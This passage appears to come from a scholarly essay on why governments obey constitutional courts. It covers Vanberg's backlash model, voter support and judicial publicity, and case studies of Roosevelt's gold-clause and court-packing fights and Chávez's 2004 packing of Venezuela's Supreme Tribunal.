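Vanberg also tested whether judges anticipate evasion. He studied all the published senate decisions from 1983 to 1995 that directly concerned a statute. According to Engel's summary, the court was more likely to strike a statute down if it had held an oral hearing, especially if someone who spoke there argued that the statute was unconstitutional. Vanberg treats both as signs that the public would notice if the government ignored the ruling. The court was also more likely to strike down an old statute when a new government had taken office and itself thought the statute unconstitutional, because that government had little reason to evade the ruling. The court was less likely to strike statutes down in complicated fields such as economic regulation and social insurance.

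All four results fit the model, but they concern what judges decided, not whether parliament then obeyed. Each also has another possible explanation. Hearings are rare, and the judges choose when to hold one. The senates held them in four of the 36 decisions from 2011 that Engel examined. Judges who already intend to strike down a statute may hold a hearing to draw attention to the case. Vanberg expects them to do this, but in that case the hearing did not make them bolder. Judges may also defer on social insurance because they doubt their own expertise.

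National elections offer a better test because judges do not set their dates. Krehbiel (2019), in *Elections, Public Awareness, and the Efficacy of Constitutional Review*, argued that voters are more aware of court rulings near an election, which makes it easier for a court to assert itself. Krehbiel found that the electoral cycle affected the German court's decisions. The judges still have some control over when they announce rulings, so they could hold a bold one until a campaign.

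Public opinion about the disputed law also seems to matter. Sternberg and colleagues found that, in cases the opposition brought to the German court, judges were more likely to strike down the law when the opposition's position was more popular. They leave the reason open. Judges may fear that the government will evade an unpopular ruling, or they may share the public's view of which laws are bad.

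### Why voters would defend a court

Vanberg takes public support for the court as given. But most voters never read a judgment, and a ruling against a government they elected may look to them like interference. In *Court of Public Opinion* (2004), Stephenson, whose repeated game explained restraint between parties, proposed a reason for voters to side with the court. Voters often cannot tell whether a law helps or harms them. If judges know more about the law and do not simply share the government's interests, a ruling against it gives voters useful information.

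Suppose, for example, that 30 of every 100 new laws harm the public. The court strikes down 80% of the harmful laws and 10% of the harmless ones, which makes 24 harmful laws and 7 harmless ones. A voter who knows only that the court struck down a law should think it 77% likely to be harmful, up from 30%. That voter has good reason to punish a government that keeps the law anyway. But if partisan judges still strike down 80% of the harmful laws but also 60% of the harmless ones, the likelihood is only 36%, and the voter learns very little from the ruling.

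On this account, a court has to earn public support, and a new court has had no chance to do so. Clifford Carrubba (2009) modelled how a new court might start. Several governments have agreed on common rules, such as keeping their markets open to one another. They all gain if everyone follows the rules, but each is sometimes tempted to break them. Even a court that cannot use force can help by establishing who has broken a rule and whether they had a good excuse. At first, governments obey only when losing the others' cooperation would hurt them more than obeying. If citizens come to see that the rulings generally benefit them, they begin to punish governments that disobey, and the court can then win obedience to more demanding rulings. A court that takes on a powerful opponent too early may never reach that stage, as may have happened to Russia's two-year-old Constitutional Court, which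 Yeltsin closed in 1993.

Other scholars think that people accept rulings out of a sense of duty. In *Why Do We Comply With the Judicial Branch?*, James Gibson argues that a legitimate court can persuade the losing side that the court has a right to decide. His main example is the US Supreme Court's ruling on the 2000 presidential election. The judges split 5 to 4, largely along partisan lines, and more than 500 law professors challenged the decision's legitimacy, yet opposition ended almost at once. Gibson accepts that fatigue and resignation may have helped end it. He also argues that when people see a court in the news, they absorb its symbols, such as robes and grand buildings, and respect it more even when they dislike the decision. He says other scholars accept this theory more readily than the evidence about individuals justifies.

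Legitimacy can strengthen backlash. A voter who believes that courts have a right to decide will be angrier when a government ignores one, so the government has more to lose if it is caught.

### How judges use publicity

If obedience depends on what voters notice, judges have a reason to publicize their decisions. Jeffrey Staton studied how the Mexican Supreme Court promoted some of its decisions to the press and not others. In his model, as Grundmanns describes it, a court can promote a case to increase media coverage, but it risks journalists misreporting the decision. Judges also have a reason to avoid attention if they expect the government to ignore them whatever happens, because publicity will only show more people how weak they are.

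Judges can also choose how plainly to write. Vague orders, which earlier work linked to lower compliance, make it harder to tell whether a government has obeyed. Sternberg's 2019 dissertation compares the popular German court with France's less popular Conseil constitutionnel and argues that judges use language either to pressure a government or to hide likely disobedience from the public. A vague ruling may therefore be a sign that the judges expected to lose an open conflict with the government. Valdivieso-Kastner's *Monitoring High Court Rulings in New Democracies* reports that high courts in these countries monitor compliance only in some cases, mainly when social pressure is high.

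Judges have less control over publicity than these models might suggest. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) examined the German court's decisions, its press releases and the newspaper coverage that followed. The court was more likely to issue a press release when a decision was hard to read, which is consistent with the judges wanting the public to understand it. But newspapers were less likely to cover a decision when its press release was easier to read, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

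Reformers have often put more faith in judicial councils, which help select, promote or discipline judges. Nuno Garoupa and Tom Ginsburg compared councils in many countries in *Guarding the Guardians* (2009) and found little relationship between their design and the quality of the judiciary. Their measure of quality did not cover government compliance, but Vanberg's model gives a reason to doubt that a council alone would improve compliance much. A council that judges control may protect them from retaliation for a bold ruling, but it cannot make voters notice when the government evades one. *The Case for Judicial Councils as Fourth-Branch Institutions* (Kosař, Šipulová and Kadlec 2024) distinguishes four types of council, ranging from those controlled by judges to those controlled by politicians. An average over all four could easily hide an effect that only one type has.

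### When voters take sides

Experiments give the backlash account some direct support. In *The Costs of Court Curbing*, Driscoll and Nelson described politicians to survey respondents and varied whether those politicians proposed to weaken the courts. They found some evidence that the public would punish the ones who did. But respondents learned about the attack from the researchers, so the experiments test whether voters care about an attack but not whether they would notice it, which matters just as much in Vanberg's model.

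Voters may also judge the same act differently depending on who does it. *Trust in the Judiciary and Partisan Reactions to Judicial Checks* (Gandur 2025) argues that in Argentina, rulings against the government change people's opinion of the whole judiciary in ways that depend on which party they support. In polls, Americans also divided along party lines over Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the US Supreme Court.

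Partisanship weakens deterrence because a government's own supporters may excuse its evasions, and it can't lose the votes of opposition voters it wasn't counting on. Suppose a backlash would lose the government 30 units of support, 24 from its own supporters and 6 from undecided voters. If three-quarters of those supporters excuse their own side, the loss falls to 12. To deter an evasion worth 10 units, the chance of its being noticed must then be five in six instead of one in three.

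Germany's court is also vulnerable to this. Kai Arzheimer (2024) found that identifying with the far-right party Alternative for Germany undermines trust in the court. In 2025 parliament had to postpone the election of three judges to the court after a public campaign of personal attacks and misinformation against one nominee, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf. The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Fear of "Supreme Court-ization"* calls the dispute unprecedented in the history of the Federal Republic. If voters come to see the judges as belonging to one party or another, they will learn less about a law from the court's ruling on it, as in the example of the partisan court.

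Rulings that protect unpopular people create a different problem, because the majority may be united against the court. The parents who won the crucifix case were few, and most of the voters who might have punished Bavaria's government for evading the ruling did not share their beliefs. Support for the court then has to come from people who want the government to obey a decision they think is wrong. Gibson stresses that a court needs legitimacy most when the losers are a majority. Some courts have too little legitimacy. He notes that Bulgaria's government once cut off the electricity to its constitutional court's building during a long conflict, and that South African officials largely ignore many of their constitutional court's decisions. Foreigners who win in court are in an even weaker position, because they cannot vote against a government that disobeys the ruling.

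### Rulers who do not fear voters

The backlash account cannot explain why a dictatorship would obey a court. In 1980 a military junta ruled Argentina, and its campaign of terror against its opponents made thousands of people disappear. The junta had appointed every Supreme Court judge for loyalty. It had also seized some profitable sugar mills and paid the owners part of the compensation before the currency lost much of its value. The owners sued for the difference and won in the lower courts. The Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 23 billion pesos, adjusted it for further depreciation and ordered the government to pay the costs of the appeal. Dauzat (2020), in *Informing the Autocrat*, found no sign that the regime punished the judges or withheld the money. This does not prove that the regime paid, but the loyal judges evidently felt able to rule against it.

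In Dauzat's explanation, a dictator keeps the officials he depends on loyal by letting them take bribes and seize property. But if they take too much, investors stay away and he loses money he needs to remain in power. He also struggles to know how much they are taking. A court helps because companies bring complaints to it at their own expense. When a judge finds that an official has seized property unlawfully, the dictator learns something about that official and can decide whether to rein him in. If he regularly enforces such rulings, investors have less reason to fear further seizures.

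This works only if the dictator trusts the judge. He can enforce the rulings of a loyal judge without checking each one, because he expects them to serve his interests. A very independent judge might rule for a company when the dictator would have preferred to let the official keep the property. The dictator would then have to review the cases himself, and the court would no longer save him trouble. Dauzat therefore expects dictators to make courts more independent to attract investment, but only up to a point. Dauzat tested the theory by examining how swings in the prices of countries' export commodities affected judicial independence, purges of judges, compliance and property rights, and reports that the results support it.

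The argument differs from the usual account of Sadat's Egypt, in which the constitutional court's independence reassured investors. Both accounts may be right, but about different investors. A company that fears local officials needs only a court that the ruler listens to, while a company that fears the ruler himself needs judges who will rule against him. In either case, the ruler obeys because the people who might sue can withhold something he wants. He has no such reason to pay a plaintiff whose money he does not need.

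Russia shows how selective this kind of obedience can be. In the 1990s regional governments often ignored the Constitutional Court's rulings against their claims to sovereignty, and one refused even to publish them. In late 2001 President Vladimir Putin pushed through parliament a law that set strict deadlines for complying with the court. It penalized regional governments that missed them but exempted federal institutions. Vanberg suggests that Putin mainly wanted to bring the regions under control.

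## Roosevelt and the US Supreme Court, 1935–1937

The Bavarian crucifix case showed that a government has little to fear from disobeying a court when voters support it. Few elected leaders have had more voter support than Franklin Roosevelt, who became US president in 1933 and won a second term by a landslide. The Supreme Court struck down much of his New Deal, a programme of laws meant to end the Great Depression and regulate the economy. In 1935 he prepared to resist the Court if it ruled against him, as he feared it would, and in 1937 he tried to pack it with new justices. The 1935 dispute is directly relevant to court-backed guarantees because it began when the US government broke a written promise to its creditors.

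### The promise to pay in gold

The United States paid for much of the First World War by selling Liberty Bonds to the public. Lenders worried mainly that the government would repay them in dollars worth less than those they had lent, so the bonds contained a gold clause. *From the Gold Clause Cases to the Gold Commission* (Dam 1983) explains that such a clause requires the debtor to pay either in gold or in as many dollars as a stated weight of gold is worth. If the government later reduced the amount of gold in a dollar, the lender would get more dollars to make up for it. Railways and other private borrowers used similar clauses.

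Roosevelt took office in March 1933 during a banking crisis. His government soon required people to exchange their gold for paper money. In a joint resolution on 5 June, U.S. Congress (1933) declared gold clauses "against public policy" and allowed debtors to pay any public or private debt dollar for dollar in ordinary money. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 an ounce to $35. This cut the dollar to 59 per cent of its former gold value, according to Richardson, Komai and Gou, in *Gold Reserve Act of 1934*. The holder of a $10,000 bond with a gold clause would now have been owed about $16,900 under the clause, but the resolution entitled him to only $10,000.

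Vladeck's *178. The Gold Clause Cases* quotes an estimate by the political scientist David Glick that more than $100 billion of American debt contained gold clauses. Enforcing them all would have added about 69 cents to every dollar owed, or some $69 billion. Companies that earned devalued dollars would have had to pay their creditors at the old gold value, and many would have gone bankrupt. The federal government had about $12 billion of gold-clause bonds outstanding when the Court heard the cases in January 1935. Enforcement would have added over $8 billion to that debt, more than the government spent in the 1935 fiscal year.

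### What John Perry won

John Perry, a lawyer who argued his own case, owned a $10,000 Liberty Bond. When the Treasury called it in for repayment in 1934, he asked for 10,000 gold dollars containing 25.8 grains of gold each, as they had when he acquired the bond. The Treasury refused, so he asked for $16,931.25 in paper money. He got that figure by multiplying $10,000 by the ratio of the old weight to the new one, which was about 15.24 grains.

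The Court decided his case on 18 February 1935, together with the cases on private debts. The justices held by 5 votes to 4 that Congress could cancel gold clauses in private contracts, because private parties make their contracts subject to its power over money. But in *Perry v. United States* (1935) Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress could not cancel the clauses in the government's own bonds. The constitution lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States", and if Congress could cancel the terms afterwards, that credit would be "a vain promise". Eight of the nine justices agreed that the government had broken the constitution, while Harlan Fiske Stone thought the Court should not decide the point.

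Perry nevertheless got nothing beyond his $10,000. Hughes reasoned that a creditor can recover only what he has lost. Congress had lawfully restricted the export and ownership of gold, so if the Treasury had given Perry gold coins, he could not have sold them abroad at a higher price. He also had not shown that his paper dollars bought less than the dollars he was promised. The government told the Court that prices had fallen so far that $16,931 in 1934 would buy 2.87 times as much as $10,000 had bought in 1918. By the same figures, $10,000 alone would buy about 1.7 times as much. Hughes called the extra payment "an unjustified enrichment". Stone and three others joined him on this point, and the remaining four justices dissented.

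The reasoning about damages has few defenders. The clause promised a quantity of gold or its value in money, not a fixed standard of living. The legal historian Gerard Magliocca has argued that Perry's loss was the difference between what the government promised and what it paid. Stone also pointed out that Perry could legally have spent the additional paper dollars, and that only the resolution Hughes had just declared unconstitutional stopped him from receiving them. Stone thought that if the resolution could still keep the money from Perry, it must be valid, at least in this situation. It would not help Perry to learn that he had "an inviolable right to performance of the gold clause" if the Court gave him no remedy.

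### How Roosevelt prepared to lose

The justices had questioned the government's lawyers harshly during the hearings. On the evening of 10 January 1935, Roosevelt met Treasury officials at the White House and told them he could not accept defeat. According to The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025), Robert Jackson, a Treasury lawyer who was there, later wrote that they discussed enlarging the Court and that "outright defiance" was possible. Jackson did not record who raised the idea of defiance or how seriously.

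Jackson told the group about a precedent. In 1870 the Court had ruled that the government could not make creditors accept paper money for older debts. President Ulysses Grant then filled two seats, one of which Congress had recently added, and the new majority reversed the ruling the following year.

Roosevelt also drafted a radio address in which he would have told the country that carrying out the decision would endanger the people, and that he was therefore "compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit". Rauchway (2024), in *Compelled to look beyond*, quotes the draft and describes a stranger idea that Roosevelt floated, which would have evaded the decision rather than openly defied it. Banks in the Federal Reserve system would pay out gold at the counter, as the Court required, but customers would have to change it back into paper money before leaving the building.

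Baude (2013), in *Jurisdiction and Constitutional Crisis*, thinks that most of Roosevelt's plan for an adverse ruling was lawful and did not amount to defying the Court. A judgment for Perry would have bound the government only to pay Perry. Every other bondholder would have had to bring a separate suit, and the government intended to meet those suits with sovereign immunity, the rule that a state cannot be sued without its consent or a recognised exception. A court without jurisdiction over those suits could not have issued a valid order for the government to disobey. Baude concedes that the plan also included a 90-day halt to payments on the bonds, for which he finds no obvious legal basis. Immunity would not have helped against a ruling that revived the clauses in private contracts. In that case, Roosevelt would have had to pack the Court or persuade Congress to remove its jurisdiction.

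Even on Baude's reading, a victory could have been worth very little overall, because Perry might have received his $6,931.25 while other people holding the same promise got nothing.

The justices may have avoided ordering payment because they had heard of these preparations, but there is no direct evidence that they had. Vladeck notes that the majority may also have shared the government's fear of economic ruin. A year earlier the same five justices had upheld a Minnesota law that delayed mortgage foreclosures, although the constitution forbids states to impair contracts. Whatever the majority's reasons, the case counts as one in which the government obeyed, because the Court had not ordered it to do anything. The political scientist Keith Whittington writes that the ruling came as a relief to the administration, but Roosevelt promptly leaked the address he no longer needed to give, so anyone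 who read about it, including the justices, knew that he had been ready to resist.

### Congress closes the courts to bondholders

*Perry* left the government at risk because a later bondholder might be able to prove a loss if the dollar's buying power fell or Congress freed the trade in gold. In June 1935 Roosevelt asked Congress to remove that risk by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued. In his *Message to Congress on Gold Clauses in Government Bonds* (1935), he described permission to sue the government as "an act of grace" and accused the litigants of seeking speculative profits at the public's expense.

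Congress agreed on 27 August in the joint resolution *Authorizing exchange of coins and currencies and immediate payment of gold-clause securities* (1935). Bondholders could take the face value of their bonds in cash at once. They could no longer sue for more, except in suits they began by 1 January 1936, and officials could use public money to pay gold-clause bonds only at face value. Title 31 of the US Code still bars such claims.

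Hughes had anticipated this in *Perry*, where he wrote that Congress had no duty to let creditors sue, but that the debt would remain "binding upon the conscience of the sovereign". A court-backed guarantee is supposed to offer more than a moral obligation. The bondholders had a written contract, a constitutional right that eight justices recognized, and a court with authority to hear claims against the government, but they still did not get the gold value of their bonds. An ordinary majority in Congress then took away their access to the court.

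Breaking the gold-clause promise hardly hurt the US government's ability to borrow. According to figures in *Perry*, the Treasury issued about $16.5 billion of debt without gold clauses between May 1933 and early 1935. Roosevelt told Congress that bonds with the clause had traded at no higher prices than bonds without it. Investors had few safer places to put their money during the Depression, so a government that needed cautious foreign lenders might have suffered more. But in this case, the threat of losing future credit did not protect the people who held the old gold-clause bonds.

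### The Court against the New Deal

The truce between the president and the Court lasted about three months. Four justices, Pierce Butler, James McReynolds, George Sutherland and Willis Van Devanter, opposed almost every New Deal law that came before them. Owen Roberts, who had voted with Hughes on gold, began voting with the four in the spring of 1935, which gave them a majority, as Smithsonian Magazine's *When Franklin Roosevelt Clashed with the Supreme Court* recounts. Louis Brandeis, Benjamin Cardozo and Stone usually supported the government in divided cases, and Hughes sometimes did.

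| Date | Law | What the Court did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 1935 | Pensions for railway workers | Struck it down | 5–4 |
| 27 May 1935 | National Industrial Recovery Act (industry-wide codes on wages and competition) | Struck it down | 9–0 |
| 6 January 1936 | Agricultural Adjustment Act (a tax that paid farmers to grow less) | Struck it down | 6–3 |
| 18 May 1936 | Regulation of the coal industry | Struck it down | 5–4 |
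| 1 June 1936 | New York's minimum wage for women | Struck it down | 5–4 |
| 29 March 1937 | Washington State's minimum wage for women | Upheld it | 5–4 |
| 12 April 1937 | Wagner Act (the right to join a union and bargain collectively) | Upheld it | 5–4 |
| 24 May 1937 | Unemployment insurance under the Social Security Act | Upheld it | 5–4 |

Roosevelt obeyed the adverse rulings. His officials stopped enforcing the industrial codes at once and stopped collecting the farm tax. Giving up the codes was easy because they were already breaking down and the Court had saved him from an embarrassing retreat, according to American Heritage's *FDR vs Supreme Court*. The farm ruling was a greater loss, but Congress replaced the law within two months. The new statute paid farmers from general revenue to plant soil-conserving crops, which also reduced the harvest of surplus crops. A government with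 a friendly Congress could thus comply with a ruling and recover part of what it had lost.

The minimum-wage ruling of June 1936 was harder to work around. The Court had already restricted federal power over wages, and it now denied the states that power. Many Republicans also disliked the ruling.

### The plan to add six justices

Roosevelt won the election of 3 November 1936 with about 61 per cent of the vote and carried 46 of the 48 states. When the new Congress met in January, his Democrats held 76 of the 96 seats in the Senate and 334 of the 435 in the House of Representatives. Yet he had appointed no justices in his first term, because none had died or retired.

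On 5 February 1937 Roosevelt sent Congress a bill that he had kept secret from most of its leaders. The bill would have let the president appoint an additional judge for every federal judge who had served ten years and did not retire within six months of turning 70. It allowed at most six additional justices on the Supreme Court. Six of the nine justices were already over 70, so if none of them retired, Roosevelt could have enlarged the Court to 15 immediately. His six appointees and the three justices who usually supported him would have had nine of the 15 votes.

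Roosevelt first presented the bill as a way to help elderly judges with their workload. This convinced few people, and it offended admirers of Brandeis, who at 80 was the oldest justice and one of the most liberal. Hughes answered in a letter that Senator Burton Wheeler, a Democrat who led the opposition, read to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 March. Hughes wrote that the Court was up to date with its work and that more justices would only slow it down.

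By then Roosevelt had begun to give his real reason. In his *Fireside Chat on the Plan for Reorganization of the Judiciary* (1937), broadcast on 9 March, he opened with the gold policy and reminded listeners that the Supreme Court had upheld it by one vote.

The Court then began to rule his way. On 29 March it upheld Washington State's minimum wage, and on 12 April it upheld the Wagner Act. On 18 May Van Devanter announced that he would retire in June. The same morning the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill, and seven of the ten were Democrats. In its June report, the committee asked the Senate to reject the bill so emphatically that no one would propose such a measure again.

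Roosevelt had promised the next seat on the Court to Joseph Robinson, the Democratic leader in the Senate. In July Robinson introduced a milder bill, which would have let the president add one justice a year for as long as any sitting justice was over 75. He believed he had the votes to pass it, but he died of a heart attack on 14 July, and several senators who had pledged their votes to him personally felt free to abandon the bill. On 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send it back to committee. At least 50 of the 70 were Democrats, since Republicans held only 16 seats and minor parties and independents four. Congress later passed some procedural reforms for the lower courts but added no justices.

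### Why a huge majority was not enough

According to a common explanation, which Braga (2019) traces through the historical literature, the plan failed because the Court's new rulings had made it unnecessary. Vladeck, in *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*, accepts much of this. He thinks Democrats in Congress found it easier to oppose Roosevelt once the Court showed signs of moderation, and that Roosevelt put less effort into the bill.

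Under the model in Whittington's *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review*, legislators should attack a court only if D > U + C, where D is the harm they expect from its unwelcome rulings, U is the value of its welcome ones and C is the political damage they expect from the attack itself. Packing a court changes all its future decisions, good and bad, so a senator has to weigh them together. A New Deal supporter who put D at 10, U at 2 and C at 5 in February 1937 would have voted for the bill. If the spring rulings cut the harm he expected to 4, he would have voted against it, even if he liked the Court no better than before.

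But the rulings cannot be the whole explanation, because many Democrats opposed the plan from the start. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia suggested in his *Radio Address on Judicial Reorganization* that the president was behaving like a dictator. Other southern Democrats feared that a president who could fill the Court at will might one day turn it against racial segregation. In Whittington's terms, these senators already valued much of what the Court did, so D was never large enough for them to support the plan.

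In the earlier illustration of political insurance, a party that expects to govern more than two-thirds of the time always attacks the court. The Democrats of 1937 could reasonably expect to govern that often, and some of them did attack the Court. But the illustration treats a party as a single actor, and Roosevelt's party was a coalition of northern liberals, city organizations and southern conservatives. A Democratic senator who distrusted the president needed protection from his own side. Executive power was therefore less concentrated than one would expect from the number of Democratic seats.

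### How public opinion moved

Senators could also see that the country was divided. A month after Roosevelt announced the plan, Gallup found 47 per cent of Americans in favour and 53 per cent against. Although Roosevelt was at the height of his popularity, only 70 per cent of Democrats supported the plan, and 92 per cent of Republicans opposed it. Lawyers rejected it by 77 per cent to 23.

Caldeira (1987), in *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, used 18 Gallup polls from 3 February to 10 June 1937 to compare support for Roosevelt's court-packing plan before and after particular events. He found that the justices' actions and press coverage had a crucial influence. Support dropped after the Court upheld the Wagner Act and again after Van Devanter announced his retirement. Roosevelt's broadcasts increased support somewhat, but the gains did not last.

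The public-backlash model mostly concerns how voters react when a government ignores a ruling. Caldeira's results suggest that judges can also make an attack on their court politically harder by giving way on policy. Voters who mainly wanted the New Deal had less reason to support court packing once the Court stopped blocking New Deal laws. This is an uncomfortable way for a court to be protected, because it works best when the judges decide as the government wants.

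Caldeira's estimates of any single effect are rough, because he had 18 polls and several events happened close together. The polls were also less representative than modern ones, because interviewers chose whom to question as long as they filled quotas for different kinds of people. Berinsky, Powell and colleagues later tried to correct the resulting distortions with statistical weights. The distortions affect estimates of the exact level of support more than estimates of how it changed, because Gallup's methods stayed much the same from week to week.

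### Did the justices give in?

At the time, most observers thought the plan had frightened the Court into changing its rulings, according to *The Court-Packing Plan and the Commerce Clause*. People joked that it was "the switch in time that saved nine". Roberts had voted against New York's minimum wage law in June 1936, then voted for Washington State's very similar law in the case decided in March 1937.

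The dates do not fit the joke, because the justices voted on the Washington case in conference on 19 December 1936, almost seven weeks before Roosevelt announced his plan. Roberts voted to uphold the law, and the plan cannot have caused his vote unless he knew about it in advance. Stone was expected to vote the same way, but he was ill, and without him the vote was 4 to 4. The Court waited for him to return and did not announce the result until 29 March 1937.

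Roberts knew that Roosevelt had won the election six weeks earlier and that members of Congress had been proposing ways to curb the Court since 1935. Even without seeing the bill, he could have guessed that a president who had just carried 46 states would act against the Court. The timing of his December vote therefore rules out the packing plan as a cause, but political pressure in general remains a possible one.

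The historian Barry Cushman has made the fullest case that law mattered more than politics, above all in *Rethinking the New Deal Court* (1998). He starts with *Nebbia v. New York*, a March 1934 case about the price of milk. Earlier courts had let states fix prices only in a special class of businesses, such as grain warehouses and railways. Roberts wrote the majority opinion, which abandoned this limit. Since a wage is the price of labour, the old objection to minimum wages had lost much of its basis almost three years before the supposed switch. Roberts later explained his vote against New York's minimum-wage law on procedural grounds. He wrote that the state's lawyers had not asked the Court to overrule its 1923 precedent against minimum wages and had only tried to distinguish their case from it.

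This explanation is not entirely convincing. Roberts could have written a short separate opinion in the New York case saying the precedent was still open to challenge. Instead he joined Butler's opinion, which defended the precedent's reasoning at length.

The timing of the Wagner Act cases makes political pressure harder to rule out. The Court heard them in the week after Roosevelt announced the plan, so the justices knew about the threat when they voted. Cushman replies that the government had stronger legal arguments by then. Congress had drafted the Wagner Act more carefully than the first New Deal statutes, and the government's lawyers chose cases that fit older rulings letting Congress regulate local events in the middle of a flow of interstate trade. One case involved a steel company that brought in ore from some states and shipped steel to others. Cushman adds that by April the plan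 was in enough trouble in Congress that the justices had no pressing reason to fear it.

The four dissenters thought the majority had simply abandoned the rule from the coal case eleven months earlier, when the Court held that labour relations in production were a local matter, however much a strike might affect trade between states. It is hard to read the two opinions together without some sympathy for the dissenters. Hughes and Roberts may have treated the steel case differently because they saw a real difference or because they wanted to find one.

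In *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, Ho and Quinn (2010) collected the justices' votes from the 1931 to 1940 terms. They estimated where each justice stood on a scale from liberal to conservative, based on whom he voted with and against across many cases. Roberts moved sharply to the left in the 1936 term, and the move appears to have been sudden and temporary. This counts against the view that he had been drifting towards the liberals since *Nebbia*.

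The 1936 term began in October, before the election, and ended the following June, so Roberts's sudden move in that term is consistent with pressure from the election, pressure from the plan or an unusual set of cases. If he thought the new laws differed legally from the old ones and the four conservatives did not, he would seem to move away from them even though his view of the constitution had stayed the same. His move was temporary, which fits political pressure a little better, because the threat had passed by the end of 1937. It could equally mean that upholding the laws in later cases would have required him to go further than he was willing to go.

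Roberts probably changed his votes because the election gave him a reason to and legal doctrine had already given him a respectable way to do it. The packing plan probably added to the pressure in the Wagner Act case, though nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

### The seats came anyway

Ho and Quinn attribute the Court's long-term transformation overwhelmingly to the justices Roosevelt appointed, which makes Roberts's motives less important than they seemed in 1937. On 1 March 1937, while senators were still arguing about the court-packing bill, Congress helped to create the first vacancy by letting justices over 70 retire on full pay. Van Devanter could then leave without financial worries, and Roosevelt gave his seat to Hugo Black, a senator who had supported the bill.

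By February 1940 Roosevelt had appointed five of the nine justices. By July 1941 he had appointed seven and made Stone chief justice. One of the seven was Robert Jackson, who in 1935, at the White House, had told him about Grant's appointments. In 1942 the new Court unanimously let the federal government limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals, a much wider power than the Court had upheld in the Wagner Act cases.

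Roosevelt lost the vote on packing the Court, but within five years he had nearly everything he had wanted from it. The defeat still mattered because he had to wait for justices to die or retire, which gave opponents time to win elections, and each nominee needed the Senate's approval. If he had lost the 1940 election, a Republican would have filled the later vacancies. Six extra seats in 1937 would have given him control of the Court at once and given the next president with a majority in Congress a recent example to follow.

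The constitution did little to prevent this, because it does not fix the number of justices. Congress started with six in 1789 and changed the number several times before settling on nine in 1869. Justices have secure tenure and pay, but Congress and the president can add enough new justices to outvote them. A constitutional amendment would have required two-thirds of both houses and the approval of 36 states, so 13 could have blocked it. The packing bill needed only a majority in each house and the president's signature, although opponents in the Senate could delay a vote by prolonging debate. In 1954 the Senate voted 58 to 19 for an amendment that would have fixed the number at nine. The House never approved it, and Congress can still change the size of the Court by an ordinary law.

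## Venezuela's Supreme Court since 1999

In 2004 supporters of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, packed the country's highest court even though they had only a slim majority in the legislature. Roosevelt had failed to pack the US Supreme Court even though his party held more than three-quarters of the Senate. Chávez's supporters succeeded partly because an earlier court had given way to him in 1999, when most of the country supported him.

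### How the old court gave way

Chávez, a former army officer who had led a failed coup in 1992, won the presidential election of December 1998. Candidates from across the political spectrum had promised to clean up the courts. In a United Nations survey that year, only 0.8 per cent of Venezuelans had confidence in the judiciary, according to Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004). Lawyers of all political views said justice was for sale. The attorney general recalled that the top administrative court had once charged set fees for different kinds of cases.

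Chávez wanted an elected assembly to write a new constitution. The existing constitution did not provide for one, and his opponents had a majority in Congress. But in January 1999 the Supreme Court allowed him to put the proposal directly to voters, who approved it in April. In July his supporters won more than 90 per cent of the assembly's seats.

In August the assembly claimed the power to reorganize every institution of the state and declared a judicial emergency. It suspended judges' security of tenure and created a commission that could suspend any judge who faced seven complaints or a criminal investigation, or who seemed too wealthy for a judge's salary. Most of the Supreme Court's justices accepted the emergency, although the court could have held that voters had elected the assembly only to write a constitution. The court's president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying that the court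 had committed suicide to avoid being murdered. Over the following months the commission removed hundreds of judges. In December voters approved the new constitution, and the assembly replaced the court with a new one, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice.

Vanberg's model helps explain why the justices gave way. They could not expect a public backlash in their defence, because hardly anyone trusted them. Human Rights Watch later wrote that even Chávez's fiercest critics supported drastic measures at first. But giving way did not save the court, which ceased to exist four months later. Resistance would probably have failed too, but it would have forced the assembly to defy a ruling openly.

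### From 20 justices to 32

The new constitution protected the Tribunal well on paper. Justices serve a single 12-year term, and the new legislature, the National Assembly, needs a two-thirds majority to remove one. All 20 justices in office in early 2004 had been appointed by a two-thirds vote, which suggests that more than one party supported them.

For a few years the Tribunal sometimes ruled against the government. In April 2002 military officers removed Chávez and installed a business leader, Pedro Carmona, but loyal troops brought Chávez back within two days. That August the Tribunal voted 11 to 8 not to try four senior officers for rebellion. The majority reasoned that the officers had acted in a power vacuum, because a general had announced Chávez's resignation. By 2004 Venezuelan lawyers commonly believed the Tribunal had ten supporters and ten opponents of the president.

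Chávez openly defied a lower court. In August 2003 the First Administrative Court, which heard challenges to most acts of the national government, ruled that hundreds of Cuban doctors could not practise in Venezuela without certification from the national medical association. Chávez said on television that the people would ignore the decision. In the following weeks intelligence officers arrested a judge's driver, police searched the courthouse, and a disciplinary commission dismissed four of the judges over an error in an unrelated case. The Tribunal left their appeals undecided for more than half a year. The First Administrative Court had too few judges to sit, and by one estimate as many as 2,000 cases against the government were pending.

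Meanwhile, Chávez's opponents were collecting signatures for a referendum to remove him. The electoral council disqualified hundreds of thousands of signatures, and the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber ordered the council to count them. The Constitutional Chamber, where Chávez's allies had a majority, overruled this order, but the government still could not rely on every chamber.

In May 2004 the National Assembly passed a law that removed this uncertainty. It added two justices to each of the Tribunal's six chambers, raising the total from 20 to 32. A nominee who failed to win two-thirds of the votes in three rounds needed only a simple majority in the fourth. The Assembly could also annul a justice's appointment by a simple majority if the justice's "public attitude" harmed the Tribunal's prestige. This in effect let the Assembly dismiss justices without the two-thirds vote the constitution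 requires. That December the governing coalition filled the 12 new seats and five vacancies.

The law's supporters argued, as Roosevelt had at first, that the judges had too much work. The justices whom Human Rights Watch interviewed agreed that at most three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. The Electoral Chamber had the fewest cases but still got two more justices. Iris Varela, a legislator from Chávez's party, said more candidly that the law would get rid of ten justices who had backed the coup.

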